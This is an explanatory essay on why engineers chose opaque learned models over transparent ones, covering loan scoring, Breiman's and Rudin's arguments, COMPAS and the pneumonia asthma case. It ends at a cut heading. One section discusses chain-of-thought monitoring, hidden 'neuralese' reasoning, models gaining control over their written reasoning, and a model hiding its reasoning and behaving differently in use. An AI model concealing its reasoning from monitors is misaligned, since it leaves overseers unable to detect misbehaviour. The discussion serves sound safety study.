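# When engineers chose opaque methods over transparent ones: history, failures and regulation

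## What makes a method transparent or opaque

In the first decades of computing, engineers usually wrote the rules a machine followed to make a decision. Engineers in many fields have since moved to methods that learn from past examples. These methods often score better on tests, but people often cannot follow how they reach an answer. Engineers have faced this choice between transparent and opaque methods in speech recognition, translation, web search, aircraft control, driving, trading, lending and government administration. Some switched eagerly, while others resisted for years. Occasionally, a court or a public outcry forced an opaque method out of use.

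A method is *transparent* if a competent person can read, follow and correct its steps from input to output. It is *opaque* if people can observe and test its outputs but cannot usefully follow its steps. Opaque methods are commonly called "black boxes". The philosophy paper *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that a black box's inputs and outputs are in plain view but the reason for the outputs is hidden.

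### One loan, decided twice

A bank might decide who gets a small loan by five written rules. It refuses anyone who is under 18, earns less than £15,000 a year, has missed more than two payments in the past year, or has debts exceeding 40% of annual income, and it lends to everybody else. A program that applies these rules is a *rule-based system*, meaning that people wrote its behaviour as explicit instructions.

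An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £13,500. Her debts are 45% of her income, so the bank refuses her under its 40% debt limit. She can check the calculation and prove any mistake in the debts the bank has recorded. If the figures are right, she knows that paying off £1,500 would change the decision. A manager who thinks the limit is too strict can change that one number and say in advance which applicants will benefit.

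Now the bank replaces the rules with a *learned model*, which gets its behaviour from data, in this case the records of past borrowers. The bank chooses a *neural network*, which consists of many numerical weights arranged in layers. It takes in 20 facts about the applicant, passes them through two layers of 50 units each, and produces a single number. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function that acts roughly as a threshold. The network therefore has 20 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 1 = 3,550 weights. For this applicant it produces 0.79, which the bank's staff take as a high risk of default, so they refuse her.

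An engineer at the bank could print all 3,550 weights, redo the arithmetic by hand over a weekend and get 0.79 again. But the printout contains nothing like the debt rule. The applicant's debts feed into all 50 units of the first layer, where they mix with her age and postcode, and the results mix again in the next layer, so she has no single weight to dispute. If the engineer changes one weight, the scores of thousands of other applicants may shift too, and the practical way to find out how is to score them all again.

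In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a strict test of transparency: whether a person, given the input and the model, could work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. Anyone can do that with five rules. He added two looser tests: whether each part of the model means something by itself, and whether anyone understands the fitting procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single answer. The bank's network fails all three. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these tests.

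### Why someone cannot see how a method works

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* is the usual source for the idea that opacity has three origins. The owner may keep the method secret, the reader may lack the training to understand it, or the method may be too complex even for the people who built it.

Secrecy can make any method opaque. If the bank never publishes its five rules, the applicant sees only a refusal. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He understood the program himself, but he defied anyone else to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one.

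Publication removes this kind of opacity, but organisations usually resist it to protect trade secrets and because they fear people will game the system. The fear has some basis. Lipton points out that a borrower can improve a credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not improve the ability to repay. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that courts and regulators should not accept either reason without scrutiny, because the same secrecy can hide bias or poor work. The paper also argues that critics overstate how much complexity prevents disclosure, since the owner of even a very opaque model can reveal what data went into it, its main design choices, and how its errors affect different groups. This is right, and such disclosure would help anyone deciding whether the bank should use the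 network, but it would not tell the applicant why the network gave her 0.79.

Lack of training is a more ordinary cause of opacity. Most applicants cannot read code, so publishing the program would help them only if they hired someone who can. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) concludes that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, since a program that is understandable in principle can still be opaque in practice to a particular user.

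Opacity that comes from complexity is harder to remove. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes between not knowing what pattern in the world a finished network relies on and not knowing how training produced that network. Even designers with full access may not know either. Training starts from an initial set of weights, which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts to reduce the measured error in the network's predictions. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to a very different result. Each adjustment also changes the conditions for the next one, and the whole course of training depends on the particular data. Stein and Raidl argue that networks would not learn the way they do without these features, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

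Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. In *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bau (2024) cites that ignorance as one reason machine learning spread slowly in the early decades.

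### Transparent to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for understanding it. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies this definition to a loan system, using roles from *Interpretable to Whom?* by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018). That paper lists six roles around any learned model, from the people who build it to the past customers whose records trained it. In most disputes over opaque methods, the people who matter are the engineer, the person affected and the regulator.

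The engineer needs to know which internal part to alter to repair or improve the system. The applicant wants to know which facts about her counted, so that she can contest or change them. Zednik observes that this mostly requires information about the world, such as her income and debts, rather than about the inside of the machine. A regulator may need to know whether the network associates a foreign birthplace with high risk, which is a question about all the applicants together.

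These wishes can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system well will game it. An explanation that satisfies one person may also be useless to another. The bank might give the refused applicant an *after-the-fact explanation*, an account of the output that a separate technique produces once the model exists, such as a list of the inputs that raised her score most. She may find it helpful, while the engineer still doesn't know how to fix the network. In Lipton's view, human loan officers are in a similar position. The reasons they give for a refusal may be informative but are unlikely to describe the process in the officer's brain that led to it.

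### Scoring a method without reading it

People who cannot read a method can still test it. Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 past loans. It fits the network to 8,000 of them and keeps the other 2,000 as a *test set*, which it uses only to measure how well the model predicts. The test loans must be separate because a model with thousands of weights can come close to memorising the cases it was fitted to. Scoring requires only the predictions and the true outcomes, so the bank can compare its old rules and its new network on the same 2,000 loans without anybody looking inside either, and the network's opacity does not put it at a disadvantage.

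The practice dates from the late 1950s. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt recalls that researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years, although statistical theory called for keeping them locked away. This did less damage in image recognition than the theory implied. The ranking of models on one dataset largely held on others, though their exact scores did not carry over. So a claim that one method beats another deserves more trust than a claim that a method is right 93% of the time. Hardt does not find the same stability in the broad multi-task tests now common for language models.

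A test set also has the flaws of the data it came from. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from sunny days and all those of enemy tanks from cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. It would have scored very well on test photographs from the same batch.

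Many comparisons use a score called *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the bank, a positive case is a borrower who defaulted. Suppose the test set has five borrowers. The model had given risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to Ana and Ben, who defaulted, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to Cora, Dev and Eve, who repaid. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. Ana scores above all three repayers, and Ben scores above Dev and Eve but below Cora. The model ordered five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

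AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows how many defaulters the bank would catch, and how many good customers it would wrongly flag, at every possible cut-off. *LxCIM* (2025) explains that random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, while an AUC of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. At 0.83, no cut-off does. For example, if the bank refuses everyone with a score above 0.45, it turns away Cora and lends to Ben. AUC measures only the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it at 0.83, even though a borrower's stated risk falls from 40% to 20%. A high AUC also doesn't show that the errors are distributed fairly, which Lipton gives as one reason why people who worry about discrimination ask to see how a model works.

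### Five kinds of model

Models differ a good deal in how easily people can understand them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, grades the common ones in *Annexe 2*, a table for organisations that use them. The statistician Leo Breiman gave his own grades in 2001.

The ICO rates *rules*, or lists of if-then statements, among the most transparent methods, but warns that longer lists are harder to understand.

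A *decision tree* is a flowchart that an algorithm builds from data. Emergency crews sort casualties with a flowchart called START, which is simple enough to memorise and apply in seconds. The best-known algorithm for building trees, CART, dates from 1984. It tries every possible question and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. It measures how mixed a group is by squaring the share of each outcome, adding the squares and subtracting the total from 1. Ten borrowers, five of whom defaulted, score 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Suppose the question "do debts exceed 40% of income?" splits them into two groups of five, one with four defaulters and the other with one. Each group then scores 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, which means it is less mixed than the original ten. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. The ICO rates small trees as highly readable.

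*Logistic regression* gives each input a weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The bank's version might start from −3, add 0.8 for each missed payment and add 3 times the ratio of debt to income. An applicant with one missed payment and a ratio of 0.45 gets −3 + 0.8 + 1.35 = −0.85. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the total, converts that to a 30% risk. A second missed payment raises it to 49%. Every weight has a plain meaning, and according to Lipton the credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability when it chose this method. He also warns that the weights can mislead. For example, the apparent link between vaccination and flu can change from positive to negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. The generalized additive model is similar to logistic regression, but it adds up one readable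 curve per input.

An *ensemble* combines many models into one. The best-known example is the random forest, which fits hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each to a random part of the data, and averages their predictions. A patient reader could follow any single tree, but the result depends on all of them, and the ICO rates the readability of the whole forest as very low.

*Neural networks* come last, and the ICO calls them the "epitome of 'black box' techniques". They offer accuracy in exchange, which became hard to ignore in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Bau describes the result as an earthquake for researchers who had designed their models to be readable.

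The order is only rough, because size can change it. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the ICO also warns about long lists and large trees. The bank's five rules are transparent, but five thousand rules written by forty people over ten years might not be, even though anyone could read each one.

### The episodes

Engineers have faced the choice in these fields, among others:

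- Expert systems, programs that encode specialists' judgement as if-then rules: 1970s to 1990s
- Speech recognition and translation: 1970s to 2010s
- Lending, insurance and medical software: since the 1970s
- Trading: since the 1980s
- Driverless cars: since the 1980s
- Aircraft and industrial control: since the 1990s
- Search engines and social feeds: since the 2000s
- Government decisions about citizens: mainly since the 2010s

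Three questions apply to each of them:

1. What drove the choice? Better accuracy is the obvious answer, but cost, competition and the way people kept score are also candidates.
2. What failed afterwards, and did opacity cause the failure or merely accompany it?
3. Did anyone reverse the choice? A *reversal* is an order, ruling or rule that makes an organisation withdraw an opaque method or return to a transparent one.

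## The view that accuracy justifies opacity

The best-known defence of opaque methods is *Statistical Modeling* (2001) by Leo Breiman, a statistician who left academia for thirteen years to work as a consultant. Breiman divided his profession into two cultures. Statisticians in the first assume how nature produced the data, for instance that an outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and then estimate the weights. Those in the second treat that process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on a test set. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, and thought the majority's approach had kept them from working on some of the most interesting problems of the time.

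His division does not quite match the one between transparent and opaque methods, since decision trees belong to the second culture but are very easy to read. But if predictive accuracy is the only criterion, opacity is no reason to reject a method that scores better.

### A failed forecast and a successful tree

Breiman traced his views to his consulting work. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to warn Los Angeles about high ozone 12 hours ahead, instead of on the morning itself. His team had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large linear regressions to the first five years, added squares and combinations of the useful variables, pruned the result and tested it on the last two years. The final model gave too many false alarms, and the project failed. Breiman regretted that he could not go back to it with newer tools.

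Nobody did go back, so the episode isn't evidence that an opaque method would have succeeded. One of Breiman's early successes, from the same years, was a transparent method with chemical knowledge built in. The agency wanted to know whether a chemical contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into. Standard linear methods worked badly because the spectra varied in length. Breiman studied the marks that chlorine leaves, turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions and had an algorithm build a decision tree from them. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

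### How a forest votes

By 2001 Leo Breiman preferred random forests. His algorithm fits each decision tree to a random part of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each question in the tree. To classify a new case, it runs the case through every tree and takes the most common answer. If 61 out of 100 trees label a borrower a defaulter, the forest does too.

Voting helps because the trees make different mistakes. Suppose three trees each err on 20% of cases, independently. The majority is wrong only when at least two err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about 10%. Real trees are trained on the same data and share many of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The random choices are meant to reduce this overlap.

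Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets. These are six of the results:

| Data set | Single tree's error | Forest's error | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Satellite | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

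A post office would misread about one digit in six with the single tree and about one in sixteen with the forest. It has little reason to care how the machine reads a postcode, so the forest is the obvious choice. On the diabetes data, the forest gets about one more patient in ninety right than the tree does, so a clinic might reasonably keep the tree, which can be read as a flowchart.

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had seen how easily people could read a tree when he studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed the result to the state's judges. One branch separated "District N", where cases took longer, and on his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because untangling the votes of 100 trees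 is hopeless. He concluded that, in general, "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

The table supports a narrower claim, because it compares forests with only one transparent method, and another might have done better on some problems. Brad Efron, one of four statisticians whose replies the journal printed alongside Breiman's paper, warned that new methods always look better than old ones. He wrote that it is easy to cheat unintentionally by choosing favourable examples or by tuning the exciting new method harder than the dull standard one.

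### When the readable model is wrong

Breiman's better argument is that a readable model may be misleading. He analyzed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 facts about each. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time, and its weights suggested that facts 7 and 11 mattered most. When he refitted it with only those two, the error rate rose to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone.

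The forest's error was 12.3%. To find out which facts it relied on, Breiman shuffled one fact's values among the patients, measured how much the error rose, and repeated this for each of the others. Facts 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest that used either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time. The two were so correlated that one could stand in for the other. A doctor who had trusted the regression's weights would have watched the wrong facts. Breiman argued that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information".

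This is a serious point, though the example is small, since the two methods differ by about eight patients. Shuffling is also an after-the-fact explanation. It shows which facts matter to the forest's predictions across all patients, but little about why the forest predicts that a particular one will die. Breiman admitted that "importance" still had no satisfactory definition.

Breiman also observed that very different models often predict about equally well. There are roughly 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and many of the resulting equations have almost the same error but imply that different inputs matter. He took this as a reason to distrust explanations based on any one readable equation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later argued that, with so many accurate models, at least one is likely to be readable.

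At times Breiman was more cavalier about interpretability. He described a computer scientist who managed money with large neural networks and explained them to clients by fitting decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs. The computer scientist said this "keeps them happy!" Breiman commented that interpretability is a secondary goal "that can be finessed" in stock prediction and credit rating.

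### When conditions change

All of this assumes that a model's accuracy on a test set will hold when the model is used. David Cox, another of the four statisticians, objected that people often want predictions about conditions unlike those that produced the data. He asked how far the human form of mad cow disease would spread in Britain, and what would happen to American cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. No test set contained the answers. Breiman agreed, and accepted that combining a simple model with scientific knowledge was reasonable in such cases. He was right to, since accuracy can justify an opaque model only where there is evidence that the model is accurate.

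More often conditions change gradually. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac (now FICO), wrote in his reply that the firm rebuilt some of its main models every 18 to 24 months for this reason. He also had further test sets collected one, two and three years after the original, which is rare. A scorecard adds up points for each fact about a borrower. One with 162 weights did better than a smaller traditional version on the original test set and on all three later ones, so the benefit of the extra complexity lasted at least three years. On the original test set, the larger scorecard also slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Hoadley concluded that a model could be both accurate and interpretable. Breiman thought the firm's method was an exception.

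When conditions changed, Breiman's remedy was to collect new data and fit the model again. This works well for flood warnings, where the forecaster soon learns whether the river rose. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Transparent methods go out of date too, so doing worse in use than in testing is not by itself a reason to prefer them. But a reader can sometimes spot a bad rule in a transparent method before it does any damage. With an opaque method, people usually find the problem only after mistakes have occurred and someone has counted them.

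### More data and more computing

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, then all at Google, defended a general policy rather than particular algorithms, as Breiman had. It argued that language researchers should give up hoping for "extremely elegant theories" and "embrace complexity". Older translation programs had relied on elaborate rules that related the patterns of one language to those of another. The statistical systems of 2009 consisted mostly of enormous tables of phrases with candidate translations, and their designers added general rules only where these worked better than memorisation, as with dates and numbers. Similarly, a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs worked badly with thousands to draw on and quite well with millions.

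They limited this policy to certain tasks. People translate documents and caption broadcasts every day, so huge numbers of finished examples already exist. People don't routinely mark up the grammar of sentences, so a program that learns to do it needs examples from paid experts, who often disagree. The policy therefore suits tasks where the data are records of the same job the machine will do. For those tasks, test results should be a fairly good guide to how the system will perform in use. Even so, a translation system trained on European Union documents may do badly with a patient's description of chest pain.

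The policy doesn't require opacity either. Anyone can look up an entry in a phrase table and correct it, but a table has too many entries for a person to read through.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that over 70 years the AI methods that made the most of growing computing power had beaten those that built in human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, he wrote, but progress then levels off, and a method based on massive search or learning overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. He thought this happened because the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex". If he is right, no program short enough to read could hold what a person knows about recognising a face.

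Some of Sutton's examples fit the argument about opacity better than others. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, and Sutton notes that learning played no large part. An engineer could state the rules of that search, even though no one could follow all the positions it examined. Chess and Go also suit his view unusually well because winning is both the test and the purpose, while a hospital has no equivalent measure of success.

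### Medicine's unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London applied this argument to medicine in 2019. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly everything relevant about loads and materials, but doctors seldom have such complete knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium has stabilized patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. A doctor's judgement about a patient may be just as hard for others to inspect.

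London added that acting on plausible explanations has killed people. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often, so researchers stopped the trial early. He concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" if they miss diseases that a more accurate, opaque model would catch.

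The comparison with drugs holds only if the opaque model has passed similar tests. Doctors trust lithium because patients who took it got better, but the only evidence for a network may be a good score on stored records. London therefore wanted developers to check a model on several data sets and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients. He also wanted regulators to limit each model to the tasks it had been tested on successfully. Few defenders of opacity ask for this much. Even a successful trial of a model in one hospital is weaker evidence about the next hospital than a drug trial would be, because the model's inputs depend on how each hospital keeps its records, while a lithium tablet is the same everywhere.

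Other ethicists reply that accuracy is only part of what helps a patient. If doctors ignore an output they can't interpret, or follow it when they shouldn't, a less accurate model that they understand may produce better results.

### Readable and hidden reasoning in language models

The dispute has reached language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text one small piece at a time. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that a model can do only so much computation before each piece, a limit that researchers call its depth. To solve harder problems, the model writes down intermediate results, called its *chain of thought*, and takes them in again as input. Asked to multiply 417 by 268, a model might write that 417 × 200 is 83,400, that 417 × 68 is 28,356 and that the sum is 111,756, and a person can check each line.

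The alternative is to run the model's internal numbers through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything, which engineers call *recurrent depth*. The model may still work out 83,400 along the way, but only as a pattern across thousands of numbers, and the reader sees just the answer. Some researchers call such hidden reasoning "neuralese".

The case for letting a model reason without writing out its steps is performance. English is inefficient for computation, since each written word preserves only a little of the detail in the numbers that produced it. Reusing layers also lets a company get more out of a smaller, cheaper model, as Hashim notes. But OpenAI reported in 2025 that reading chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out, had helped it catch a model misbehaving during training. Even with written reasoning, the network that produces the words remains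 opaque, and the words are an incomplete record of what happens inside it.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere asked developers to protect the record of reasoning in a model's chain of thought by considering how their design decisions would affect it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) accepted that anyone reading this record would miss some misbehaviour, but still considered it a rare and fragile opportunity.

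The appeal was first seriously tested in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique, which a source identified as recurrent depth, had improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little without writing things down. According to Hashim, he did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 appeal, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and he has warned against a race towards models that no one can monitor. The appeal also asked developers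 to measure and report how readable their models' reasoning is, and the European Union's code of practice now has developers file that report with the EU's AI Office.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra probably still has to write down much of its reasoning, and Greenblatt's verdict looks premature. But the performance argument leaves out that benchmarks score only the answer, so a model can hide its reasoning without lowering its score. If the model then behaves differently in use, the people responsible for it have one fewer way to notice.

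Two months later OpenAI published less reassuring findings in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki helped to supervise. The researchers examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control the content of their written reasoning. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, which means better prediction of the next piece of ordinary text. Training by reward and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers called their measures of both abilities imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

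This makes the choice less like Breiman's, since he could avoid opacity by choosing a decision tree over a random forest. Developers who reject recurrent depth may still find their models' written reasoning less and less informative, because they are all working towards better prediction. On 5 December 2026, draganover presented further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Draganover calls on every leading laboratory to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning improves as perplexity falls, as OpenAI has done, and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought.

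## The view that the sacrifice was often unnecessary

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thinks that, for a large class of problems, Leo Breiman was wrong to believe that accurate models are usually hard to interpret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as age, income or number of past arrests. She wrote that on well-prepared data of this kind, neural networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She had worked on many high-stakes problems in medicine, criminal justice and energy, and had yet to find one that needed a fully opaque model.

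Cynthia Rudin came to this view while working on a project, begun in 2007, to predict which New York manholes would catch fire or explode. Her team used dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and cable records dating as far back as the late nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the performance of the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by showing power engineers a readable model, because the engineers' comments helped them find and fix mistakes in the data. Benchmarks that give every method the same fixed data can't measure that gain.

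### One good model among many

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the abundance of equally good models that Breiman had noticed. He called it the *Rashomon effect*, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin turns it against his claim that accurate models have to be complex. Her argument has four steps:

1. Choose a family of models and a tolerance, say one percentage point. The *Rashomon set* is every model in the family whose error is within that tolerance of the best one's. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases, the set includes every model that is wrong on 21% or fewer.
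2. Suppose the set is large. It then probably contains whole neighbourhoods, meaning a good model together with all the models that predict nearly the same things.
3. Suppose also that simple models can imitate complex ones closely. If a simple model gives the same answer as the best complex one on 99% of cases, its error rate can be at most one point higher.
4. The simple model is therefore in the set too, and is about as accurate as the best.

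*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, gives conditions under which a simple, accurate model provably exists. The proof doesn't show how to find the model, and the search can be extremely hard. Rudin and other colleagues therefore recommend a quick check in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). An analyst fits several very different methods to the data, and if they all score about the same, the set of accurate models is probably large and the search for a simple one is worthwhile.

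### Noisy problems and nearly settled ones

The size of the set depends mostly on noise. A problem is noisy if the same input can lead to different outcomes. Two borrowers may have identical records, but one loses her job and defaults. If 30% of the people with that record default, no model that uses only the record can predict more than 70% of their outcomes correctly. Many models can get close to that limit, and a more complex model can improve on them only slightly.

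Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) add in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so a very flexible model tends to fit the accidents of its own sample and do badly on new cases. They argue that analysts notice this and switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share are about equally good. But this is a tendency, and Rudin's group admits in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that it is easy to construct cases with a tiny Rashomon set (the set of about equally good models). The group says only that most real tabular datasets seem to have a large one.

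In other problems, the input nearly determines the answer. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so better models can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that this is why enormous neural networks dominate computer vision and language, but she writes that they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems.

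Her explanation works well for images but less well for language. Engineers train a chatbot to predict the next piece of text, and most sentences could continue in several ways, so this problem is noisy by her definition. Neural networks still easily outperform simple models on it, so noise alone doesn't guarantee that a simple model will do. A better explanation for their advantage is that her other assumption fails, because no short list of rules comes close to imitating a good language model.

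Rudin thinks engineers can make part of the model readable even in vision. Her group built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might match the head to a typical clay-colored sparrow's head and the throat to another sparrow's throat, then add up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A birdwatcher can check which parts it matched, but not how it calculated the similarity between two heads, so only the last stage is transparent.

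### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin argues that Breiman found so few simple, accurate models because he had poor tools for finding them, not because such models are rare. The trees in Breiman's comparisons came from CART, which never checks whether a different tree would have been better overall, so he was judging decision trees in general by the performance of one algorithm.

Newer algorithms search for the best whole model. They minimise this quantity:

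share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If it is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Ten rules that are wrong on 30% of cases have a total score of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Three rules that are wrong on 33% have a lower score, 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, so the algorithm chooses them. Trying every possible list could take longer than the universe will last, even for a fairly small data set. An algorithm called CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge groups of lists without checking each one. It took less than a minute to find the best list for records of arrests in Broward County, Florida.

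That list predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if he or she is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin compared it with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that defendants have challenged. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but in Broward County the two methods had similar accuracy and similar rates of false positives and false negatives. A long form also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. Rudin cites other studies in which simple and complex methods predicted reoffending about equally well, for several types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

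This comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it from surveys, and it is opaque because the company keeps it secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if it were published. The comparison does show that the courts got no extra accuracy in return for the secrecy. Rudin suspects that COMPAS is still used for financial reasons, since nobody has a clear way to profit from three rules that anyone can copy.

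### Asthma and the pneumonia network

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team refused to use the network on patients.

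The reason was that another program had learned from the same patients' records that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought it was probably true of the records. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care, so they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

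But the researchers wanted to use the model to decide who should get hospital care. It would have rated people with asthma as low-risk, and doctors might have sent them home without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive. A test set could not have revealed the danger. Its asthma patients had received the same care, so learning the rule would have improved a model's score.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) openly stated the assumption that turned out to be wrong, which was that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The data covered only hospital patients, and sending people home at random to check would have been unethical.

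The team could have repaired this fault in the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about the faults they didn't know about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

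The team inferred that the network must have learned what the rule program had learned, though people often tell this story as if the team had seen the network make the mistake. No hospital used the network, so no patient was harmed. The data caused the problem, as Caruana himself says, but opacity would have made it much harder to notice.

The team also seems to have given up less accuracy than the two AUCs suggest. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching results. The researchers trained eleven models on 1,601 patients and tested them on another 686, counting deaths, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as dire outcomes. The best neural model, which averaged ten networks of 15,104 weights each, scored 0.863, and logistic regression scored 0.774. A model made of 35 learned rules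 scored 0.851, which was 0.012 below the networks and not significantly worse. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on only 800 patients, and the researchers suspected that their way of choosing variables had hurt it on the full set. Most of the gap between the networks and logistic regression therefore probably came from a badly fitted regression.

### Editing the asthma curve

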